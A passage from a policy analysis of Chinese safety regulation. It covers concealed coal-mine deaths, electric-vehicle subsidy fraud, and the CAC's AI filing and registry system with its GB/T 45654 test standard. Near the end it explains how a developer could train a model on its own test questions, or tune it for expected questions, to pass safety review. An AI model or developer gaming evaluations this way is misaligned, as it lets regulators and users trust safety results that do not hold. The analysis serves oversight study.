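In their model, *m* is fixed, but officials and mine owners can reduce it by hiding accidents. Suppose a shortcut has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident and outsiders learn of nine accidents in ten, so the official has a 9 percent chance of being punished. If outsiders learn of only three in ten, that chance falls to 3 percent, and the penalty would have to be three times as large to deter the official as much. A harsher penalty also gives everyone involved a stronger reason to hide the next accident.

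### Death ceilings and hidden accidents

In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", numerical limits on several kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would hold back officials' promotions. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared these limits with reported deaths from 2005 to 2012, using figures from People's Daily and the work-safety administration.

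Fisman and Wang found that, for every category of death, far fewer provinces finished just above the ceiling than just below it. Officials cannot control exactly how many people die in accidents, so the two numbers should be about equal. Some officials may have stopped dangerous work as they neared the ceiling, but false reporting is the simpler explanation for such a sharp break in every category.

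The programme probably saved lives as well. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that extended the safety incentives to city officials. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call strong incentives good or bad. He advised their designers to predict both how inspectors will make workplaces safer and how they will manipulate the figures.

In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Liu (2023) examined records of 13,350 accidents from 2000 to 2005, more than half of them in coal mines. Liu compared the change in deaths after 2004 in provinces affected by the death cap with the change in other provinces. Reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 42 percent relative to the other provinces. Road deaths did not clearly fall.

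The contrast has two possible explanations. The fall may be genuine, because officials can inspect a mine more easily than they can change how people drive. Or officials may have hidden deaths, which is easier underground than on a public road. Accidents that kill three people face more scrutiny from higher levels of government than those that kill two, so officials have a reason to report three deaths as two. Liu found fewer accidents with three deaths but no matching rise in those with two, which is evidence against this common form of cheating.

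Some mine operators hid whole accidents. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) collects 180 cases from official, court and media sources. After a gas explosion killed 36 miners at the Jiajiabao mine in 2005, the owner had 17 of the bodies taken to Inner Mongolia with county leaders' approval. In 2008, managers at the Lijiawa mine kept an accident that killed 35 people secret for 85 days by destroying evidence and paying journalists 2.6 million yuan.

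The government responded with prison terms of up to seven years for concealment and company fines of up to 20 million yuan. Yang and colleagues found that courts and regulators rarely imposed the new penalties, and that cover-ups continued at large, legal mines. Local branches of the national regulator still depended on local governments for money. The new chain of responsibility also made higher officials answerable for the worst accidents, so they could gain from a false report by their subordinates.

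### Did Chinese mines really become safer?

Official figures cited by Yang and colleagues show that coal mining deaths fell from 3.85 per million tonnes in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Yang and colleagues question how much of this success story is true, but Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement.

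The arithmetic supports Wright. If the true death rate had not changed since 2001, mines would have had to hide about 98 percent of all deaths in 2019. Even if they hid half, the true rate would have been 0.16, still 96 percent lower than in 2001. Cover-ups on the scale Yang and colleagues describe make the official figures too low, but the death rate still fell.

Closing small mines explains part of the improvement. Small township and village mines produced about 35 percent of China's coal in 2003, and one estimate put their death rate at nearly ten times that of the larger state mines. If the large mines had taken over all of that production with no change in their death rate, the national average would have fallen by roughly three quarters. The official rate fell to about a fiftieth of its earlier level, so the remaining mines must have become much safer too.

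Wright attributes the improvement partly to economic development, changes in the labour market and the health of the coal industry, but considers state policy central to its speed and size.

Serious failures have continued. On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed 82 people and injured 128, with two still missing in early June, according to *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation after Shanxi coal mine* (Global Times, 2026). The national regulator had listed the mine as disaster-prone in 2024. Zhao Yongjin, a local leader, had inspected it a few months before the explosion, according to *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety* (Zhang, 2026).

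The authorities then investigated Zhao, three county safety officials and Hu Haijun, who headed the national regulator's bureau in Shanxi. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reports that Hu is suspected of corruption but that the authorities gave no details. If the suspicion is correct, moving supervision to a national body did not prevent corruption among its officials.

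Small accidents attract much less attention. Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Shanxi court jailed 41 people over 48 fatal mining accidents that killed 54 workers between 2006 and 2022. The offences included bribery and failure to report accidents. At least 42 of the accidents must have killed exactly one person. The deaths continued for 16 years, whereas railway policy changed within weeks of the Wenzhou collision.

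### Electric vehicles: subsidies, fraud and fires

China began promoting electric vehicles on a large scale in 2009, with a programme to put 1,000 of them on the road in each of ten cities. Central subsidies reached 60,000 yuan for a car and 500,000 yuan for a bus, and many local governments added their own.

The first problem was fraud. In September 2016 the Ministry of Finance named five manufacturers that had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan. Some had claimed for buses that were unfinished or had no batteries. The companies had to repay the money, and one lost its licence to make vehicles. The government also began to require manufacturers to send live data from their vehicles to a monitoring system, which made it harder to claim for a bus that was never driven.

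The subsidies also affected battery safety. From 2017 a manufacturer could receive more money for a car whose battery stored more energy per kilogram, and the thresholds for the extra payment rose over the next two years. That encouraged a switch to nickel-rich batteries, which store more energy than the iron-phosphate type but are more likely to overheat and burn. In January 2016 MIIT had stopped adding buses with nickel-based batteries to the list of subsidised models while it assessed the risk, but a year later cars with such batteries could earn the extra payment.

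The market regulator counted at least 40 fires in electric and hybrid vehicles in 2018. Battery safety standards had existed since 2015. They were formally voluntary, but MIIT required manufacturers to meet them before it approved a model. The government published mandatory standards in May 2020, and they took effect in January 2021. If one battery cell overheats, the car must now warn its occupants at least five minutes before a fire or explosion endangers them.

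A stricter version took effect for new models in July 2026. It requires that the battery not catch fire or explode at all in the same test, and adds tests for impacts from below and repeated fast charging. Models already approved have until July 2027 to comply.

China's fire service recorded 640 fires in electric and hybrid vehicles in the first quarter of 2022, 32 percent more than a year earlier. But the number of these vehicles in the country had grown by about 59 percent in 2021, so the risk of fire per vehicle probably fell. A change in battery type may explain much of that drop, since many manufacturers returned to iron-phosphate batteries as subsidies shrank and the cost of these batteries fell.

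China introduced mandatory battery standards almost twelve years after its first large electric-vehicle programme. The standards have lasted so far, and the government has tightened them without waiting for a disaster on the scale of the Wenzhou train crash.

### When safety caught up

The four cases differ in ways that help explain why some corrections were faster or more complete than others.

| Case | Visible harm | Operators | Regulator separate from promoter | Reports hard to falsify | Result |
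|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer lending | Only after a platform stopped paying | About 5,000 | Not locally | No | Industry closed after five years |
| High-speed rail | Yes | One | Partly, from 2013 | Yes, for crashes | Fast and lasting correction |
| Coal mining | Disasters yes, single deaths less so | Very many, later far fewer | Partly, from 2001 | No | Large improvement over two decades, with serious failures |
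| Electric vehicles | Yes | Dozens | No | Partly, through live data | Mandatory standards after nearly twelve years |

The visibility of harm seems to matter most to how quickly the leadership acts. It acted fastest after a crash that the whole country could see. It was slower to act on fraudulent lenders whose customers were still receiving interest, and on mining deaths that happened one at a time.

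Rules are easier to enforce when there are few operators, because a regulator can inspect them all. The railway had a single operator, so one decision in Beijing could slow every train. In coal mining, the government reduced the number of mines while it tightened the rules. It could not gradually shrink and regulate a field of 5,000 lenders, many of them fraudulent, and ended up closing them all.

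The best evidence for having an independent regulator comes from the coal mines between 1998 and 2001. Electric vehicles are an exception, because MIIT both promoted the industry and wrote its safety rules. Manufacturers had their own reason to prevent fires, since buyers can avoid a brand whose cars catch fire. Miners in poor counties have less choice, and rail passengers had no rival network.

Mines became safer even though some owners hid bodies, so safety could improve without reliable reporting. But without it, the government could not tell which provinces had improved and which had only kept their reported deaths below the ceiling.

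Four well-known cases cannot prove that these conditions cause safety to catch up, and the conditions often occur together. Money could also explain the improvement, since mines and railways became safer while China was growing richer and local governments had funds to spend. Many of the local governments now carrying out AI+ are short of money.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

Some AI failures will be as visible as a train crash. A collision involving an automated car, for example, leaves wreckage, witnesses and a police report. But the victim of a wrong benefits decision or a missed diagnosis may never learn that AI was involved. In Jia and Nie's terms, *m* is then close to zero, so even a severe penalty deters very little.

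Fairly few companies develop large models, and the CAC can keep their public products off the market. But AI+ aims to put those models into very large numbers of factories, hospitals, schools and offices. Clearing a model does not ensure that a county hospital has connected it to the right patient records or trained its doctors to check the results. With so many operators, supervising AI in use is more like supervising small coal mines than supervising the railway.

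Regulators are only partly separate from promoters. The split between the NDRC and the CAC separates the two roles better than the old Ministry of Railways did, but MIIT still does both jobs for much of industrial AI. When a city government buys a system for its own offices, it may be customer, promoter and supervisor at once. The mines were in a similar position when provinces controlled them.

Reporting is probably the weakest point. Mining deaths are easy to define even when officials hide them, but there is no agreed unit for counting AI failures. A national target for "AI accidents" would invite the same manipulation as the death ceilings, with more room for argument about what counts. Electric vehicles offer a more promising model. Operators of AI systems could automatically send records of a system's actions to a body outside the office or company that uses it. The records would make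 a hidden failure easier to find later, though someone would still have to recognise it as a failure, and they could contain sensitive personal data.

AI has an advantage over the earlier cases because regulators acted sooner. The CAC was screening public generative models two years before the State Council published AI+, while peer-to-peer lending grew for nine years without binding rules of its own. Chinese regulators also know these failures well. The CAC and MIIT, for example, both signed the 2016 rules on peer-to-peer lending.

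AI also changes faster than the products of earlier industrial campaigns. A railway signal or a battery design stays in production for years, so a standard that takes three years to write can still be useful when it appears. Developers replace AI models within months, and a new version can fail in ways that the tests for the old one did not cover. Rules about how organisations test, monitor and withdraw systems would stay useful for longer than rules about a particular model.

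A dangerous mine takes time to build and affects the people near it, but thousands of offices can install the same faulty AI model in a week, and all of them may then make the same mistake. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair the fault for every user at once, far faster than a carmaker can recall batteries. Copies that users have downloaded and changed are harder to correct, because the developer may not know where they are.

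In all four industries, the main corrections also came after people had been hurt. Officials could stop trains, close mines and replace batteries, and the damage was limited enough for the country to learn from it. Making corrections after the harm is tolerable for a faulty office assistant, but it is a poor approach to an AI failure that would be too large to correct afterwards.

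## The algorithm registry and model filing

Before a company offers an AI product to the Chinese public, it has to file the product with the CAC. The number of products filed has risen sharply since the State Council published the AI+ document, and some local governments pay companies to file.

The gate has three parts:

- The algorithm registry dates from 2022. A company describes its algorithm, assesses the risks itself and receives a number.
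- Model filing dates from 2023. Officials examine and test a large generative model before the public can use it.
- Product registration is a lighter procedure for products that run on a model someone has already filed.

Officials use the word *beian* (备案), roughly "putting on record", for both the registry and model filing, and *dengji* (登记) for product registration. English-language sources often call all three "registration".

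*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reconstructs the system from 17 official Chinese documents and the published entries, and compares it with the British government's register of its own algorithms.

### A new chatbot in the registry

The filing rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but the regulations define neither phrase. Pi and colleagues found that in practice the requirement extends to all AI services open to the public, including chatbots and image generators, even if a foreign company developed them. A small Shenzhen company whose chatbot advises tenants on their rights would therefore need a filing number, although both phrases seem to describe a social network better than a service like this.

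The CAC first applied this test to recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on news and video apps, under rules that took effect in March 2022. The rules on deepfakes (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023) used the same test. Reusing the test let the CAC bring new kinds of AI into an existing system quickly, but it still concerns influence over the public, not other risks such as bad legal advice.

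The application is an online form in three parts:

- The company: its business licence, website licence and signed commitment, with identity papers for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm.
- The algorithm: its data sources, design, logic and safeguards.
- The product: how users reach each function, how many people use it each month, how they can control personalisation, and how the company protects minors.

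The company also writes a safety self-assessment on one of seven CAC templates, which cover different kinds of algorithm. A video app has to explain how it keeps its recommendations varied, while a company that uses an algorithm to schedule work has to explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions. The provider of a public chatbot has to cover the security of its model and data, users' rights and the effect on online content. A firm that supplies generative AI to other businesses fills in a similar template without the part on online content.

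Officials then check the application. Pi and colleagues describe this check as procedural, which means the CAC relies heavily on the company's own assessment. If the application passes, the CAC issues a number.

The company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days after making it, so people may use an altered chatbot for two weeks before the CAC learns of the change. If the company closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the entry.

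### Testing the model

If the tenants' chatbot runs on the company's own large model, the company also needs model filing. It submits four more documents: the user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and test questions. In practice, the benchmark for the tests is a national standard that took effect in 2025.

Much of this work happens in person. The company meets the local CAC office, officials test the model and comment, and the company revises its application, sometimes over several rounds. The national CAC then completes the filing. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person steps. Officials can therefore ask for improvements that aren't covered by any written rule, but a company has little to cite if it thinks a demand is unreasonable.

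The company can avoid most of this by building its chatbot on a model that another developer has filed. It then registers the product with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues describe this registration as record-keeping that requires no substantive approval beforehand. Once the product is online, the company must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's information page.

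| | Algorithm registry | Model filing | Product registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Seven kinds of public-facing algorithm | Large generative models offered to the public | Products that run directly on a filed model |
| Handled by | CAC, online | Local CAC office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Official review | Check of the documents | Repeated consultation and testing | Mainly record-keeping |

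The lighter procedure saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. But if the tenants' chatbot uses an outdated copy of the housing rules, it will give wrong advice even though the underlying model passed every test.

### What the public entries show

By November 2025 the registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. About 76 percent of the organisations had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Growth accelerated sharply in mid-2023 and came almost entirely from generative AI, which made up about 87 percent of all entries (67 percent were services for end users and 20 percent were technical support for other businesses).

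A company's number of entries is a poor guide to its importance. DeepSeek had only two, and the first appeared in June 2024, seven months before its R1 model made the company famous.

The CAC publishes little about each algorithm beyond its name, category and purpose, the company and product it belongs to, and its filing number. It does not publish the company's self-assessment or the technical details, so someone using a chatbot can find out that it has a filing number but not what risks the company identified. The CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents and has no website where people can search them.

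The British register has the opposite strengths. It covers government bodies instead of private companies and had only about 80 records by 2025, but anyone can search them and read about a tool's data, risks and safeguards. Nobody outside the body that files a record checks it, and there is no formal penalty for failing to file one. In one record, two police forces listed 46 risk factors that their tool used to assess domestic abuse cases and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, although other sources showed that the tool was on hold.

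Publishing that record let outsiders notice that the assessment was missing, though it did not keep the record accurate. In China, only the regulator can compare a company's promises with its conduct.

### From near-licensing to faster approval

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completed 64 filings of generative AI services in 2023, when approval was close to licensing, and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 registered products, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

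| Period | New model filings | New product registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, average for two months | 74 | 55 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April | 72 | 49 |
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

Filings were slow at the start of 2026 and then were well above the 2025 average. Product registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn. The figures for January to April come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Those for May and June come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and Yicai also reported those for July and August.

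The numbers may have risen because more companies applied, and some had been through the process before, so the increase does not prove that the review became easier. But officials in Beijing told a press conference in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Such guidance could make companies better prepared, or it could only teach them to satisfy the reviewers.

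In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan present the rising number of filings as a sign that China is confident it can control its models' output. They add that regulators may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, while a post can spread to millions. This is a reason to worry less about political content but not about bad medical advice, since a chatbot can mislead 10,000 patients one at a time.

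### Paying companies to register

Local governments have added money to the legal duty. Some pay developers for getting through the gate:

- Shenzhen's Nanshan district offered up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, according to a 2024 notice that Pi and colleagues cite.
- Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offers up to 1 million yuan for a company's first model filing and up to 200,000 yuan for its first algorithm registration, the technology site Laoyaoba reports.
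- Chongqing's policy for software and information services (2025) provides 500,000 yuan for a company's first model filing.
- Zhuhai's draft measures for AI and robotics (2025) would raise the maximum subsidy for computing costs from 50 to 60 percent for companies that have registered a deepfake-type algorithm or filed a generative AI service. A company that spends 10 million yuan on computing could gain an extra 1 million.

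Others pay companies that buy AI models. The Star's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024) reported that Shenzhen businesses could receive up to 2 million yuan for buying registered models. Rules from the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology normally limit these "model vouchers" to 1 million yuan a year per company, with a maximum of 2 million, and require the company to use a model that has completed filing with the CAC.

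The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area covers up to half the cost of using a model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. Its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* requires the model to be filed, even when the customer runs it privately on its own machines. The customer and the supplier must be unrelated companies, which makes it harder to claim the subsidy for a sham sale.

### Compliance or a performance target

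These rewards may draw small companies into the system. Many participants are probably small, since a large number of organisations have only one entry, and the paperwork and testing can be a serious expense for them. Without a reward, a company that expects nobody to notice its unregistered chatbot has little reason to pay for compliance.

The rewards may also turn a safety check into something that companies and officials collect. A simple calculation shows when each effect is likely. Let *C* be the cost of registering, *R* the reward, *q* the chance that regulators catch an unregistered product, and *L* what the company would then lose. A company with a real product registers when

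*R* + *q* × *L* > *C*

A company with no real product has nothing to lose from a takedown, so it registers only when the reward *R* exceeds the cost *C*. Suppose that registration costs 200,000 yuan and that a company with a real product has a 5 percent chance of losing 1 million yuan if it doesn't register. Its expected loss is 50,000 yuan, which is less than the cost of registering, so it won't register without a reward. With a reward of 160,000 yuan, it registers, but a company with no real product still doesn't. With a reward of 1 million yuan, both register.

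These numbers are invented, and a district may rarely pay its maximum. Still, they suggest that a reward should cover only part of the cost of compliance. Payments to customers carry less of this risk because the customer must want the product enough to pay the rest of the price.

The registry data fit both explanations. Haizhu and Chongqing pay a company only for its first entry, so a company could register a trivial algorithm for the reward and still have just one entry. If they paid for every entry, more companies would probably have several. Entries also surged just as generative AI took off and became subject to the rules, so the growth might have happened without rewards. A better test would compare similar districts before and after one of them began paying.

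The registry had about 3,900 entries for generative AI services in November 2025, but only 1,183 services and products had passed model filing or product registration by the end of that year. The reason for the gap is unclear. One product can use several algorithms, and a simple voice or image tool may not need model filing. Some companies may also have registered products they never launched. The CAC could check this, because applicants report their monthly users, but it does not publish those figures.

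Local officials can easily count and compare filings. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total. A city that advertises its rank has little reason to want its companies to fail review. The national CAC limits this conflict of interest in model filing because it has to complete each filing. Product registration, the procedure that grew fastest in 2026, has less protection because the local office handles it.

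The rewards probably bring some companies into compliance that would otherwise have ignored the rules. Their main weakness is that a company earns them by getting a registration number, whether or not it keeps the product safe afterwards. Haizhu attaches a safety condition to a different subsidy, which lets a model company claim up to 90 percent of its rent only if it has had no major safety accident. Local governments could similarly hold back part of the registration reward until a product passes a second check a year later.

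### What the gate misses

The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A manufacturer can therefore use AI to plan production, and a bank can use it to sort loan applications, without filing the model. Other rules may still apply, such as those for medical devices or cars, and officials' use of AI raises separate questions. But much of the AI+ initiative concerns factories, offices and other workplaces closed to the public, so the filing requirement is weakest in some of the places where the government most wants AI to spread.

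The system partly covers services sold to businesses. The registry has a category for companies that provide generative AI as technical support, and these make up a fifth of its entries. But a registry entry requires only a self-assessment by the company and a document check. A supplier whose model never reaches the public can avoid the testing that comes with model filing.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. Once a developer has released the weights, anyone can download them, change the model and run it privately without telling the developer or the CAC. The download may also lack some safeguards. A keyword filter, for instance, is usually separate software, so a company that downloads only the weights does not get it. The company has to go through the CAC if it offers the model to the public, but not if it only uses the model internally.

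The voucher schemes reduce this gap. The Beijing development zone pays for privately installed models only if the CAC has filed them, which extends filing to workplaces where the law does not require it. A company that wants no subsidy can still install an unfiled model. The condition also does not ensure that an altered copy behaves like the version officials tested.

The largest gap in the filing system may be its handling of services that change after filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China had filed 1,112 generative AI services by the end of August 2026, and says it recorded a change to only one of them in the next two months. Developers update their models often, so many more services must have changed in some way.

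Not all of those changes break the rules. The duty covers the information that the company filed, and a small update may leave that information accurate. A developer may also file a new version as a new service, which would then appear among the 133 additions. Yicai reported in November 2026 that Apple had extended the filing for its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, so some companies do update their filings when they expand a product. But a new device is much easier to notice than a change in a model's behaviour. Unless companies report such changes or officials retest the models, a filing number shows only that some version of the model passed.

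The CAC can close gaps by extending the system. It filed seven services that run on phones in July and August 2026 and three more in the next two months, along with its first reported service for humanlike interaction. New rules for humanlike AI had taken effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). Each extension also gives regulators more to check.

### What regulators can verify

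Regulators know far more about these products than the public does, but Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed submissions they receive from companies. The researchers could not observe how officials check the submissions, and their study does not measure whether the system works.

Officials can easily confirm a business licence, type blocked words into a chatbot or put test questions to a model. It is much harder to establish where billions of words of training data came from, or how a model will respond to a question nobody has thought to ask. A company can also prepare its model for the expected questions without making it safer in general.

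The workload is growing too. The 133 filings in September and October 2026 average about three per working day. If reviews nationwide took two months, the average in Beijing, officials would have been reviewing roughly 130 applications that eventually succeeded at any time, as well as those that failed. This may be manageable because local offices share the work, but it leaves less time to recheck the hundreds of services already on the market.

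The CAC's published count includes completed filings but not refusals. Without a refusal rate, outsiders cannot tell whether companies prepare well, officials are lenient, or weak applicants give up before a formal decision. A high pass rate could be a good sign if officials had made companies fix real problems during review.

Singer and Sheehan report that specialist CAC teams carried out compliance audits that focused strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions. This suggests that the CAC can test models thoroughly when it considers a subject important, but it does not show that the CAC examines medical errors or faulty software with the same care.

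Once a product is in use, it would help if regulators could more easily trace a harm to a particular system. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to do this by linking registers to incident reports. China already has part of what is needed, because public products must display their model's number. If several hospitals or schools reported the same failure, regulators could use the number to check whether they shared a model. Someone would still have to collect the reports, and private installations might have no number to display.

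### Enforcement

A company that skips registration may be unable to launch its product, or may be fined or forced to take the product down. In extreme cases, the people responsible may face criminal charges. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. By early July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's website, 新华网. They also removed nine open-source datasets.

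That is almost nine times the number of services and products that had passed model filing or product registration by the end of June. The comparison overstates the number of unregistered products because the 14,000 include every kind of violation and one platform can host thousands of agents. The CAC gave no separate figure for failure to file, so the chance of being caught, *q* in the calculation above, is unknown.

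The campaign's second phase dealt mainly with content. By September, officials had acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps and removed over 5.6 million items, according to 新华网. If operators refused to correct offending products, officials could warn or fine them, or remove or close the products. The published cases involved false disaster footage, impersonation of public figures, violent videos and sexual material that minors could see. None involved a company that had hidden a change to its model or falsified its self-assessment.

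A false or outdated filing is harder to detect than a fake video, because an official can see the video on a phone but has to compare a model with its filed description to find a mismatch. The published cases therefore show that regulators punish visible harm, but not how often they detect such filings.

App stores make the basic requirement easier to enforce. Huawei added a check for filing and labelling to its store during the campaign's first phase, and other phone makers tightened their rules for developers and retested some apps already on sale. A few stores can block thousands of unregistered apps with little effort from the CAC, but they cannot block a website, or a model that a company installs on its own servers.

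## What the safety standards test

The CAC's benchmark for model filing is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services. It sets sample sizes and pass marks for testing a model's training data and answers. Most of the tests check for prohibited or offensive content, so a model can pass them and still recommend the wrong dose to a patient.

### How TC260 drafts a standard

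TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards. A national standard usually goes through four steps:

1. An agency, institute or company proposes it.
2. A working group of officials, researchers and companies drafts it.
3. TC260 publishes the draft for public comment and revises it.
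4. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue the final text.

TC260 can also publish technical documents and practice guides in its own name, which is quicker. GB/T 45654 began as a technical document in February 2024, and a draft of the national standard followed that May. The final text came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

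CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the Georgetown University research centre's translation of the final text, lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities, research institutes and government bodies, among them an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no hospital or consumer group.

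Two of the drafters, RealAI and NetEase, also sell services that help developers pass the tests, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. They know the subject well, but they would lose business if the tests became simple enough for any company to pass without help.

In spring 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI working group, WG9. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and its 89 members include the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at its second meeting, in May.

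Companies have won changes during drafting. TC260 dropped an early requirement that developers keep a blacklist of data sources, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. It also removed a rule that anyone who built on another company's model had to use one that the authorities had registered. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard* attributes that second change to objections from industry and experts.

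Industry did not get everything it wanted in the final standard. In April 2024 Alibaba called for lighter controls on training data and more reliance on checking a model's output. Its cloud company helped draft the standard, but the final text still has extensive controls on training data. CSET notes that the final text also covers personal information and copyright in much more detail than the May 2024 draft.

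### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies have no legal duty to follow. But filing is compulsory for public models, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 lists supporting this filing as one of the standard's purposes. A developer that ignored the standard would have to convince officials some other way, without knowing what they would accept.

This arrangement predates the standard. The 2024 technical document was also formally non-binding, but regulators used it to assess services and companies followed it because it was, for a time, the only official text with detailed security requirements for generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

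Developers normally run the tests themselves. They can hire an outside agency, but almost none had done so when Bit Wise examined the May 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. NetEase told developers that provincial CAC offices often expected more than the written minimum, and advised them to prepare at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000. NetEase sells compliance services, so it gains when companies think the requirements are hard to meet.

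Start-ups can pay for help with the paperwork. A ChinaTalk writer who posed as the founder of a student start-up received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for help with filing a generative AI service. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days while the start-up worked on the model, with a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. A small company may need such help, but the quality of the documents doesn't show how well the model was tested.

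### The 31 risks

An appendix to the standard divides the risks into five categories. The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
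| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The developer can divide the other 870 questions as it likes. It must update the bank at least once a month.

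The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. The list must cover the first two categories, with at least 200 keywords for each political or public-order risk and 100 for each form of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three categories. This is partly sensible, since a keyword can identify a banned slogan but not a wrong diagnosis. The difference in minimums also fits Bit Wise's conclusion that political content is the regulators' first concern.

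### Checks on training data

Before collecting data from a website or other source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" (a term that covers nearly all the listed risks), the developer cannot use the source. The developer repeats the check after collection and then filters everything that remains.

An assessor examines at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

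The developer has to keep licences for open-source data, contracts for purchased data and collection records for anything it gathered itself. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, and every one that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis.

Developers would find that rule very hard to meet if officials applied it strictly, because internet text is full of names. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on data sources and copyright were hard to enforce, and a company could hide the data it should not have used. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter rules when Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

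### Tests of the model's answers

The developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank, puts them to the model, and has people judge the answers. It also has software judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Separate tests check whether the model refuses the right questions. The developer writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each for these tests, and draws at least 300 from each.

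| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on unnecessary refusals covers sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A chatbot that refused every question about them would fail. The test measures only whether the model answers, so a false account of a historical event counts the same as a true one.

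The developer writes the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, but does not require new ones for the final test. A developer could therefore train a model on the same questions later used to test it. The tests that officials run during filing provide some protection if their questions are different.

### What a 90 percent pass shows

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, which is just enough to pass. For a sample of size *n* and an observed pass rate *p*, the usual measure of random error is

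√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's true pass rate probably lies between 88 and 92 percent. The sample is large enough to distinguish a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent from one at 80 percent, but not from one at 89 percent, which would pass the test on about one sample in six. The standard does not limit how many times a developer can draw a new sample.

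If the model then received 10 million requests with the same mix of questions, it would fail about 1 million times, or between roughly 800,000 and 1.2 million times allowing for random error.

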